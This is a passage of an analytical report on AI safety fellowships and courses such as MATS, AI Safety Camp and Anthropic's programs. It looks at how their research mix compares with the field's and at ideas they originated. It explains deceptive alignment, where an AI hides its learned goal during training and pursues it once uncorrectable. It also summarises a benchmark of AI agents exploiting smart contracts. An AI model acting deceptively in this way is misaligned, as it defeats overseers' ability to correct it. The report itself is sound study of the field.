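Still, 687 people, or 31% of all applicants, selected the theory track in summer 2026, and 36 of them received an offer from some part of the program. Applicants could select several tracks, so theory was not necessarily their first choice. One person with no technical background said it was very hard to find a mentor who would let them simply think and write about intelligence, and that most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. In the same discussion, a MATS mentor said they had deliberately chosen participants who would be happy to spend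 the whole program thinking, without much pressure to produce visible results.

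## Did programs follow the field, its funders or its employers?

BlueDot's course and then MATS introduced newcomers to AI control within months of Redwood Research's first paper on it. This would be expected if programs followed the field, but the other areas fit that explanation less well. Scalable oversight took years to reach newcomers, while some newcomers were working on dangerous-capability evaluations before METR existed as a separate organisation. Programs and research groups also share donors and employers, who could have influenced both at once.

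### How long did new areas take to arrive?

Mechanistic interpretability dates fairly clearly from March 2020, when Chris Olah's group at OpenAI proposed that researchers could understand a neural network by tracing its "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable computation. Scalable oversight was already one of the topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. The table shows when a course first taught each area and when a fellowship first offered places in it, with the time since the dates above in brackets.

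| Area | Starting point | First course unit | First fellowship places | How firm are the dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Circuits proposal, March 2020 | Late 2021 (about 1½ years) | Winter 2022-23 (nearly 3 years) | Fairly firm, but the course unit covered interpretability in general |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | METR becomes independent, 2023 | ARENA, by 2025 (up to 2 years) | MATS, summer 2022 (about a year earlier) | Starting point doubtful, because METR's team was already at work inside ARC |
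| Scalable oversight | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | January 2022 at the latest (5½ years) | Winter 2023-24 at the latest (7½ years) | Firm start, but newcomers may have met the topic earlier |
| Control | Redwood's paper, December 2023 | March 2024 (3 months) | MATS, summer 2024 (6 months) | Firm |
| Technical governance | MIRI's new team, by spring 2024 | March 2024 (no clear gap) | ERA, summer 2024 (a few months) | Weak, because the area has no agreed beginning |

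These gaps depend heavily on when the programs began. AGI Safety Fundamentals and MATS both started in 2021, so neither could have taught circuits in 2020 or scalable oversight in 2016. AGI Safety Fundamentals included interpretability by the end of its first year. By 2024 BlueDot was revising an established course every few months and could add control almost as soon as there was something to read about it. The shortening of the gaps from years to months therefore doesn't show that organisers had become more attentive to new research.

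AI Safety Camp is a partial check on this because it has run since 2018. Two of its six teams in 2021 examined the internals of trained models, about a year after the circuits proposal, though they may have had reasons unrelated to the proposal.

The early date for evaluations at MATS comes from one mentor, Beth Barnes, whose team left ARC to become METR the following year. The gap almost disappears when measured from the start of her own work. Her participants joined a project that she, an established researcher, had chosen, so the date alone doesn't show that newcomers led the shift to evaluations.

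The gap for technical governance could be six years or nothing, depending on the starting point. BlueDot first taught the subject six years after GovAI published its general governance agenda in 2018, but just as MIRI was beginning to explore the technical side. The gap therefore gives little support to any explanation.

Why an area entered a program is also a separate question from when it grew there. Interpretability's highest recorded share at MATS came in winter 2023-24, almost four years after the circuits proposal. The published agenda made that peak possible, but something else must explain its timing. Even for control, only BlueDot's course clearly followed the field. At MATS, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris was among the mentors in summer 2024, so the program gained the new idea and someone to supervise work on it at the same time.

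### Does the mix at MATS match the field's?

If programs follow the field, their mix of topics should resemble that of established researchers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, sorts about 800 links to the year's research by agenda. A count from September 2025 lists 620 full-time staff at 68 active technical safety organisations. The table compares both with the people named on MATS posters that summer.

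| Area | Research outputs, 2025 | Staff, September 2025 | MATS, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Evaluations | 24% | 16% | 19% |
| Oversight and control | 9% | 2% | 34% |
| Theory or agency | 8% | 2% | 10% |

The first column covers 772 outputs and excludes the review's separate lists for individual companies. Evaluations include red teaming. Oversight and control include safeguards, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and using AI to supervise other AI. Most of the remaining outputs concern training methods, models' values and personalities, or groups of interacting agents.

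MATS was fairly close to the field in interpretability and evaluations, but had a far larger share of its people in oversight and control. Some of that difference comes from the categories. The staff count gives each organisation a single label, so all 40 people it lists at Anthropic count as interpretability and all 30 at Google DeepMind as miscellaneous. The review has separate headings for topics such as emergent misalignment, which MATS might have placed under oversight. If everything the review calls "black-box safety" counted as oversight and control, the area would have 32% of outputs, close to the figure at MATS. The true difference lies somewhere between the original gap and this much smaller one, and MATS probably gave the area more weight than the field did.

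Theory also had at least as large a share of places at MATS as of jobs at established groups. The count includes only eight people at active organisations devoted to agent foundations, about 1% of the total, and lists MIRI's technical research as having ended in 2024. MATS's agency track was broader than agent foundations, but even in winter 2023-24 agent foundations alone had 8% of participants. If MATS had copied the field's distribution of jobs, it would have offered fewer places in agent foundations.

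Both sources have gaps and errors. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda, left out policy, and admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to turn into a paper. One reader found that three entries had made-up titles, although their links were correct. The staff count lists one organisation twice, and a researcher at another said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.

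The definition of the field matters even more. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on improving models' behaviour after initial training. If they count as safety researchers, a large part of the field does work that MATS has never had a track for.

The clearest mismatch is in governance. According to the same series of staff counts, non-technical staff grew from about 100 of the field's 400 people (25%) in 2022 to about 500 of 1,100 (45%) in 2025, yet only 11% of the posters at MATS in summer 2025 were on governance and strategy. Specialised fellowships make up for some of this. A rough estimate from spring 2026 puts the year's graduates at 2,000 to 2,500 from research fellowships and several hundred from governance fellowships, so perhaps a fifth of the newcomers were in governance. However, fellowships may be a less common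 way into governance, because employers there often want experience in government.

### What did experts want more of?

Opinion surveys give another way to test the claim, because programs might respond to what leading researchers consider important before the field itself changes. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 research areas, according to its abstract, and ranked the areas by multiplying their ratings for importance and tractability. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Research on interactions among AI agents also ranked highly.

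Evaluations made up almost the same share of MATS in summer 2025 as eighteen months earlier, so MATS had not anticipated the experts' enthusiasm for them. Nor could it have responded to the survey that summer, because it had chosen its mentors before the results came out. The experts were also judging what researchers could achieve with $10 million over two years, not how to divide newcomers among areas.

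By February 2026, leaders of the field mostly wanted extra resources to go to areas other than technical safety research. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people who attended a small summit on existential risk chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US.

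The question was about what to add to existing work, so the leaders may still have thought technical research important. One critic also thought that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about the subject, and that the organisers had given attendees influential memos to read before polling them. Still, if programs follow the field's leaders, they should offer more places in policy and advocacy in cohorts after 2026. Several of MATS's newer tracks fit this prediction, but there are no participant figures for them yet.

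### A funder's doubts about agent foundations

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research in 2016, when MIRI's summer program was the main way for newcomers to learn agent foundations. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

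The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The advisors mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion.

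Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its assessment because few people were qualified to judge the research, and it wanted a variety of approaches in a field with so few researchers. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early, and hoped that the new machine learning agenda might produce better results. Part of the money was a reward for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

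In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, explained his own view in more detail. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He also thought that a very promising agenda would have won more support from AI researchers. Based on these two doubts alone, he gave MIRI's approach about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if the theory matured.

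Dewey then compared MIRI's theory with the alternatives. Developers might be able to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to ask for help when it is unsure. Dewey argued that the system would not need a perfect model of human values, because even a rough one would let it infer that people do not want it to kill them. If this approach worked, MIRI's theory would add little, so he lowered his estimate to 10%. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that probability theory had proved useful in machine learning, and that a good theory of logical uncertainty might be similarly useful.

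Dewey made an exception for decision theory, which he believed MIRI had advanced considerably as a branch of philosophy. Few professional philosophers had taken up the work, but he attributed this to social and communication problems. He did not explain AI researchers' lack of interest this way, because his technical advisors understood the alignment problem and were still unconvinced.

Part of Dewey's reasoning applies directly to entry programs. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. Agent foundations was less useful for this because it attracted few machine learning researchers. A funder that reasons this way will prefer subjects that appeal to the people it wants to recruit, even if it considers another subject equally important. Dewey added that any subject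 used for recruitment should also be among the most promising. He still wanted to support some of MIRI's work because other funders were likely to neglect it.

There is little sign that these doubts changed the early programs. The 2018 summer program still taught decision theory and logical uncertainty, and CFAR, which ran it with MIRI, was an Open Philanthropy grantee. In late 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, so the earlier refusal could not have held MIRI back for long. If the funder's preferences influenced what newcomers learned, they probably did so later, when its money helped newer organisations grow.

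The field's influence is also hard to separate from the funder's. Amodei and Olah advised Open Philanthropy in the same year that they led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the main alternative to MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy's judgment was partly theirs, so a program that shared it might have been following both the researchers and the funder.

### How donors could influence MATS

Ryan Kidd said in 2023 that MATS's list of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He added that MATS largely agreed with those preferences.

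Donors could affect the mix of research without choosing any project. In winter 2023-24, the number of participants depended on how much money MATS raised, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Donors also influenced who continued afterwards. MATS accepted 72% of the 50 people who applied for the program's extension that spring, and outside funding was an important part of its decision. The money usually came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker. Halfway through the program, every participant had to write a research plan, and many reused parts of it in a grant application. Participants choosing between a conventional project and an unusual one therefore had a practical reason to consider what a grant-maker would like.

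Money doesn't explain the shift from interpretability to oversight and control very well. MATS planned the change for summer 2024, when funding was not limiting its plans. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy launched a large call for technical safety proposals, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas, including control evaluations and several kinds of interpretability. MATS had announced its new priorities nine months earlier, so it cannot have been responding to the call, although it may have known about the funder's interests from private conversations.

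MATS had several large donors by late 2025. In a report on what employers want from newcomers, John Teichman of MATS thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb's review of the field. Having several donors should make MATS less dependent on any one of them, though it would change little if they all prefer the same kinds of research.

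### Where did participants want to work?

Before a career fair in early 2024, 23 of the 63 MATS participants told organisers which employers they most wanted to see there. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the top choices. The policy researcher who criticised MATS's mix blamed this result partly on the program's selection.

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and admitted this might bias him, thought the preferences were reasonable. Participants often continue in the same area after MATS, and the largest group worked on interpretability. Anthropic had an excellent interpretability team, and there were few alternatives outside the companies. Oversight work often needs a lot of computing power and access to the best models. The government institutes and METR mainly offered jobs in evaluations, a much smaller area at MATS.

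The two arguments are compatible, because Nanda explains how people's research areas led them to prefer certain employers, and the critic is concerned with how they came to work in those areas. If MATS had given a third of its places to interpretability and a third to governance, its participants would probably have favoured different employers. The survey therefore doesn't show whether anyone chose a subject for the jobs it might lead to. MATS also asked participants only whom they wanted to meet, and later realised it had forgotten to include Microsoft among the options.

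Mentors' ratings of how much each participant was motivated by reducing the risks of AI are a little more suggestive. Of those who scored 5 out of 10 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Kidd thought that lab mentors were probably stricter and probably also had more participants with other motives. A commenter considered the second explanation much more likely. If so, the employer may have attracted some people to lab mentors' streams. But the lower-scoring group had fewer than ten people, and only 3.7% of the MATS alumni surveyed said they were working on making AI more capable.

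Hiring outside the labs moved in a different direction from MATS. Six of the interpretability organisations in the 2025 staff count had opened in 2024, and together they had 57 staff by September 2025. The only new organisation in the count devoted to control had one staff member. During the same period, MATS was moving places from interpretability to oversight and control. The comparison leaves out control hiring inside the large companies, which could have been substantial. Still, a program that followed only job openings would have had less reason to cut interpretability when new employers were appearing in that field.

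Employers probably had more effect on the style of research. Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an established agenda. They had too few senior researchers to train beginners, so they relied heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A fellowship gives them several months to see someone work. Some interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.

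These preferences favour mentored, empirical projects over long periods of independent thought. They may not last, because most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would value people who create new research paradigms more highly, as AI took on more of the routine experimental work. Teichman thought that training people to set agendas might already be worth more to the field than training more people to carry them out. His report summarises impressions from interviews and does not count how many employers held each view.

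### When the employer runs the program

In a fellowship run by an AI company, the employer supplies the money, the mentors and often the job afterwards. Anthropic invited applications for its first Fellows Program by January 2025 and planned to start in March with 10 to 15 people. They would work full-time for six months with Anthropic mentors, and each would aim to be a lead author of a paper. The research areas included adversarial robustness, dangerous-capability evaluations and scalable oversight. MATS already had a similar format and covered similar subjects.

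Anthropic later reported that more than 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full-time on safety and many others were doing safety work elsewhere. The program now provides about $15,000 of computing power per fellow each month, nearly twice the $8,000 advertised in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a permanent job there. The arrangement resembles MIRI's first summer program, but the subject is empirical machine learning.

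The company's programs have since expanded beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Skills in the systems and reinforcement learning tracks are useful for building more capable models as well as safer ones, so someone counting entrants to AI safety should not automatically include everyone in the program.

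Anthropic also recruits people who would once have been more likely to apply to a theoretical program. Its four-month *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position is open to people with a PhD or similar experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, and pays between $100,000 and $167,000. Fellows look for important open problems in their own field and use the company's model, Claude, to make progress on them. They also design tests and training tasks for judgment on questions that have no single checkable answer. Philosophers in this position help evaluate and improve an existing model's reasoning rather than trying to define how an ideal agent should reason, as they might have done at MIRI.

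Anthropic (2026) has opened a residency of six weeks to six months for senior people. It is looking for professors, founders and experienced engineers, with or without a background in machine learning, and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. One potential mentor is Evan Hubinger, who supervised the trial that became MATS. The company says that the ability to frame an agenda is becoming the most important skill in AI research, which is close to what employers told Teichman, but residents start on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers.

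Labs influence independent programs too. At MATS in summer 2026, Anthropic ran the session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and other groups pitched projects to the "megastream". The researcher who pitched a project usually became its main mentor and made the main decisions about its milestones. MATS tells applicants that people from this stream often go on to long-term jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI.

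One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* said that most fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". The respondent did not object to this, but wanted more programs for experienced people who could start organisations. The description fits the megastream fairly well, but GovAI and AI Safety Camp much less. Even in the megastream, some proposals came from outside the labs, and participants could pitch their own ideas.

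The researchers who pitched projects were agenda-setters, mentors and potential employers, so participants' final topics can't show which of these roles mattered most. A list of the projects nobody chose would be more useful, but MATS has not published one. If participants passed over interesting work from small groups in favour of similar work from the labs, the prospect of a job would be a plausible reason.

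## Did entry programs ever set the field's agenda?

An entry program led the field on an idea if few people were working on it beforehand, participants or mentors developed much of it during the program, and people outside the program then built on it. Good work by newcomers to a busy area doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a prize-winning paper that nobody uses. An idea that former participants have a year later may owe as much to what they did in between as to the program.

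Three ideas meet these conditions fairly well: a theory of how trained models could acquire goals of their own, the first experiments showing agents that pursue the wrong goal, and a simple way of steering language models by changing their internal activations. All three belong to one line of research, which moved from MIRI's summer program to AI Safety Camp and then to MATS.

### A model with its own goal

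Evan Hubinger was an undergraduate and a programming intern at MIRI when he attended its summer program in 2018. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, he recalls that people there were talking about "optimization daemons". They worried that training a model for one objective might produce a model that is trying to do something else. He and several other attendees decided to investigate, and their work became *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

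Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it does not search for anything. Training a neural network is a kind of optimization, because it searches through possible settings of the network. Training could find a network that runs its own search, perhaps because planning is a good way to solve the task. They call such a network a "mesa-optimizer". They call the training objective the "base objective" and the objective of the network's own search the "mesa-objective".

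The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose programmers train an agent to navigate mazes in which every door is red, giving it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores, so the programmers can't tell from training which goal the agent learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may walk straight to a red object instead of a door.

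Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The most worrying failure of inner alignment is deceptive alignment. For example, an agent that wanted red objects might work out that it was in training and that training rewarded going to doors. It would then have a reason to go to doors at first, so that training did not change its goal, and to pursue red objects once nobody could correct it.

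The basic worry predated "Risks from Learned Optimization". Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano had both discussed related problems publicly in 2016. The paper added definitions and an analysis of when mesa-optimizers might arise. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace the "daemons" framework, which had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution and made the problem sound too much like one about people.

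The paper led to Hubinger's internship with Christiano at OpenAI, and others quickly adopted its new terms. Richard Ngo gave outer and inner alignment separate weeks in the first published version of his curriculum. Scott Alexander used the paper as the main source for *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an explainer on his popular blog, Astral Codex Ten.

It is less clear how much of the work happened during the two-and-a-half-week program. The paper came out eleven months later, so most of the writing presumably happened elsewhere. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects 28 posts that attendees wrote on 10 July, mostly about agent foundations. One, by the paper's co-author Joar Skalse, is about how two agents with the same source code can pursue different goals. The question and most of the team seem to have come from the program, and MIRI paid for the research. Another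 co-author, Scott Garrabrant, was already on MIRI's staff.

The summer program had advertised courses in agent foundations, but its most influential work was about machine learning, so its syllabus would have been a poor guide to its effect on the field. Hubinger also disagreed with many of his later colleagues at MIRI about strategy. They agreed that inner alignment was the main obstacle to making scaled-up machine learning safe, but he was more optimistic about overcoming it.

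The theory still had little evidence behind it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger guessed that most existential risk from AI came from inner alignment failures, mainly deception. He admitted that researchers did not yet have good examples of a trained model with the wrong kind of internal objective. He thought they could not simply wait for one, because a model good at deception would reveal its deception only when it was too late to correct.

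### From the maze to the coin

A team at AI Safety Camp in 2021 produced examples of a closely related failure. The camp's own account, *how teams went about their research at ai safety camp*, lists Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as members and Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. In the resulting paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues thank the camp's organisers for bringing them together and acknowledge funding from the camp and Open Philanthropy. Of these cases, this one has the most clearly confirmed origin.

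Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation gets little reward because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that just keeps bumping into walls has lost its abilities, which is a different and usually less dangerous failure. The team did not try to show that its agents ran an internal search, so the experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

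In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues checked what the agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different goals, and neither was the coin. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

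Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

The team also proposed a mathematical test to separate the two kinds of failure. For an agent's path τ, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. p_dev(τ) is its probability if the system is a "device" following a fixed rule, averaged over the possible rules. If the agent gets little reward but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old location, and about 7% to one that got stuck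 when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The experiments were new, but several of the ideas behind them had already been published. The mouse-in-a-maze experiment implemented a proposal that Hubinger had published in 2020, and the keys-and-chests experiment came from a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The name "goal misgeneralization" also came from outside the team. Rohin Shah, who gave feedback on the project, proposed it to replace the team's term, "objective robustness failure".

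Researchers outside the camp have since developed the idea in theory and experiments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses it to argue that some ordinary improvements could make matters worse. An agent that plans with a model of the world should blunder less when that model is more accurate, but if it has the wrong goal, it would also pursue that goal more effectively.

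*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a training method intended to avoid the problem. Training usually aims for the highest average reward, so an agent that ignores the coin loses little if the coin is rarely out of place. Training can instead minimise the agent's worst regret, the largest gap between the reward it gets and the reward it could have got, so that rare levels matter as much as common ones. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training for average reward approximately succeeds, but not when training to minimise worst regret does. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

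### Steering a network from the inside

Alex Turner's team at MATS began by studying one of the camp's agents, a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in a maze (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted with 82% accuracy where it would go, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

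The researchers then looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through its layers, they found 11 of 128 channels whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in one channel, often sent the mouse toward a place they chose. Their control was only partial, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of locating it.

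The same approach worked on language models. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the model's internal activity at one layer for each. Subtracting the second record from the first gives a "steering vector". The researchers multiply it by a number c, which sets the strength of the effect, and add it to the model's activity at the same layer while it processes a new prompt:

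new activity = old activity + c × (activity for "Love" − activity for "Hate")

Without steering, GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it generated "you're a wonderful person". The technique did not always work. For example, the team failed to find a vector that made the model write in French.

The paper's first version lists MATS, under its old name, as the affiliation of Turner and two co-authors, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini. On their team's page, Turner and Cloud claim to have pioneered steering vectors for large language models. This is a little too strong, because other researchers had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. Those researchers used optimization to find each vector, and Turner's team showed that a subtraction was often enough, which made experiments much faster.

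Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery), a participant in the next cohort, then made the method more reliable. She worked in the summer of 2023 under Hubinger, who was by then a MATS mentor. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of examples instead of using a single pair. One answer in each pair might be factual and the other invented, for instance. They added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt, or subtracted it to get the opposite effect.

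By 2025 steering was a standard technique, used well beyond MATS by researchers with no connection to Turner's team. *Angular Steering* (2025), which controls behaviour by rotating a model's activity, cites both papers, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites the first. Citations alone are weak evidence of influence, but researchers also tested and used steering. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark from Stanford, compares steering methods with prompting and further training, and Anthropic used steering in its work on models that recognise tests.

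Some of the earlier uptake was less independent. Turner's maze network study built on the camp's paper, but it came from another entry program. Hubinger attended the first program in this sequence, advised the camp's team and mentored in the third. Lee Sharkey, who thought of the coin experiment, also became a MATS mentor. A small group of people carried the ideas from one program to the next, so it would be wrong to count each step as a separate discovery by the field.

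### Founders who credit MATS

Jesse Hoogland took part in MATS in the winter of 2022-23, also under Hubinger. He now runs Timaeus, a research group that works on developmental interpretability, partly with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Hoogland calls MATS the turning point in his career, but according to the biography MATS publishes, the program led him to help organise two conferences, and the research agenda came out of those. Developmental interpretability therefore fails the test, because its founders developed it after the program.

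Apollo Research fails as an example of a program setting the field's agenda, but for a different reason. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, was in the same cohort and says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He says that founders need to know and trust one another, and that MATS let them see each other's work before they committed to anything. But his publications from that period were about interpretability, including why a model's performance can get worse before it improves as the model grows, while Apollo became best known for evaluations. Helping the founders find each other may have mattered more than any paper, but it does not show that evaluations at Apollo began as a MATS project.

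Both statements appear on a MATS page inviting people to apply. The page has 13 testimonials, which represent about 2.5% of the more than 527 alumni MATS reports. MATS had an incentive to choose people who had succeeded and were grateful. The founders may be right about their own careers, but their statements can't show how often the program has this effect.

The MATS website also lists a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and three others. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the separate features behind those responses. *AXBENCH* tests the method, among others. This could well be a fourth success, but a website listing is weaker evidence than the camp paper's acknowledgements, and it doesn't establish how much of the work participants did during the program.

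### A case from 2025

On 1 December 2025, participants from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program published a study of how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain). They built a benchmark from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Some of the attacks happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. On those contracts, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced exploits worth $4.6 million in total, according to MATS's summary.

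The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in a simulation. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving a profit of only $218. The result still suggested that an automated attacker could cover its costs, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

The project clearly took place within entry programs, but it is a weaker example of leading the field. Anthropic had already published work on AI and hacking. The project was new in measuring hacking ability in money instead of the share of tasks a model completes, which is useful to anyone deciding how much to spend on defence. To meet the last condition, other evaluators would have to adopt the measure, and one year is a short time for that. The steering papers took about two years to become the subject of a benchmark.

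Turner's stream has other recent candidates, including *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper on removing unwanted abilities from a model. It earned a spotlight in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, but a spotlight reflects reviewers' opinions and is only weak evidence that others will build on the work.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Even without the 2018 summer program, somebody would probably have written about the problem of learned goals, because MIRI's researchers had been discussing it for at least two years. But a later paper might have drawn different distinctions, and the distinction between inner and outer alignment affected how courses presented the whole subject. The program's clearest effect was on who wrote the paper. Hubinger had come to MIRI to write software, and the paper started his career in alignment research.

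The case for the camp is weaker on this point. Langosco and colleagues report that Koch and Langosco independently thought of demonstrating goal misgeneralization, and Hubinger had already published a proposal for an experiment. With three people considering similar ideas, a similar result would probably have appeared within a year or two without the camp. The camp deserves credit for assembling a team that could produce the result in 2021. Sharkey chose the set of games and thought of the coin, while Langosco and Pfau modified the environments.

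Other groups were close behind on steering. In 2023, separate groups used added vectors to make models more truthful and to make them carry out simple functions, such as naming a country's capital. Turner was also an established researcher who could have pursued the idea without MATS. When MATS asked its mentors in winter 2023-24 what they had given up to mentor, 74% said they would have spent the time on projects they were already pursuing outside the program. Most mentors were therefore bringing their existing work to MATS, and participants probably helped it go faster.

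MATS made more difference to what its participants did. Of the 60 in summer 2023, only 13 thought they would otherwise have spent the summer doing research with a mentor. The following winter, 8 of 63 thought they would otherwise have done mentored alignment research. These are guesses, and people who have just been accepted may undervalue their alternatives. But they suggest that many participants would have worked on something else without MATS, even if many of the ideas would still have appeared.

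### Influence through numbers

A program can also change the field without producing new ideas, by adding people to some areas and not others. MATS warned in 2024 that it might "unintentionally steer" the field's composition in this way. One cohort had about 60 participants, equivalent to 12% of the estimated 500 technical researchers in the field.

That figure overstates MATS's share of the field's research, because the main research period lasted only about ten weeks. Sixty people working for ten weeks contribute 600 weeks of work, while 500 researchers working 48 weeks a year contribute 24,000. The cohort therefore did about 2.5% as much work as the rest of the field did in a year, and two such cohorts would have done 5%. Participants were also less experienced than those researchers, and most were working on their mentors' agendas.

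Entry programs have a larger effect over the long term, because many participants stay in the field. By staff counts, the field had roughly 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, an average gain of 100 a year. MATS trained 123 people in its summer 2023 and winter 2023-24 cohorts, and it now reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. At that rate, about 98 people from those two cohorts would eventually work in the field, almost as many as the field gained in an average year.

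MATS produced only part of the field's growth, though. Some participants were already doing safety research, others became PhD students or went into policy, and some new staff replaced people who left. The 80% is MATS's own figure and covers a broader field than the staff counts. Even so, a program that trains this many people has much more influence over the next generation of researchers than its share of current work suggests.

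MATS has the most influence in small research areas. If it had moved ten people into interpretability in 2025, they would have joined more than 100 staff at safety organisations. Ten people moving into agent foundations would have outnumbered the eight staff at organisations devoted to it. Control was also a small area when MATS planned to double its places in oversight and control for summer 2024. Redwood had supplied the idea of control, but MATS decided how many newcomers would work on it and related problems that summer.
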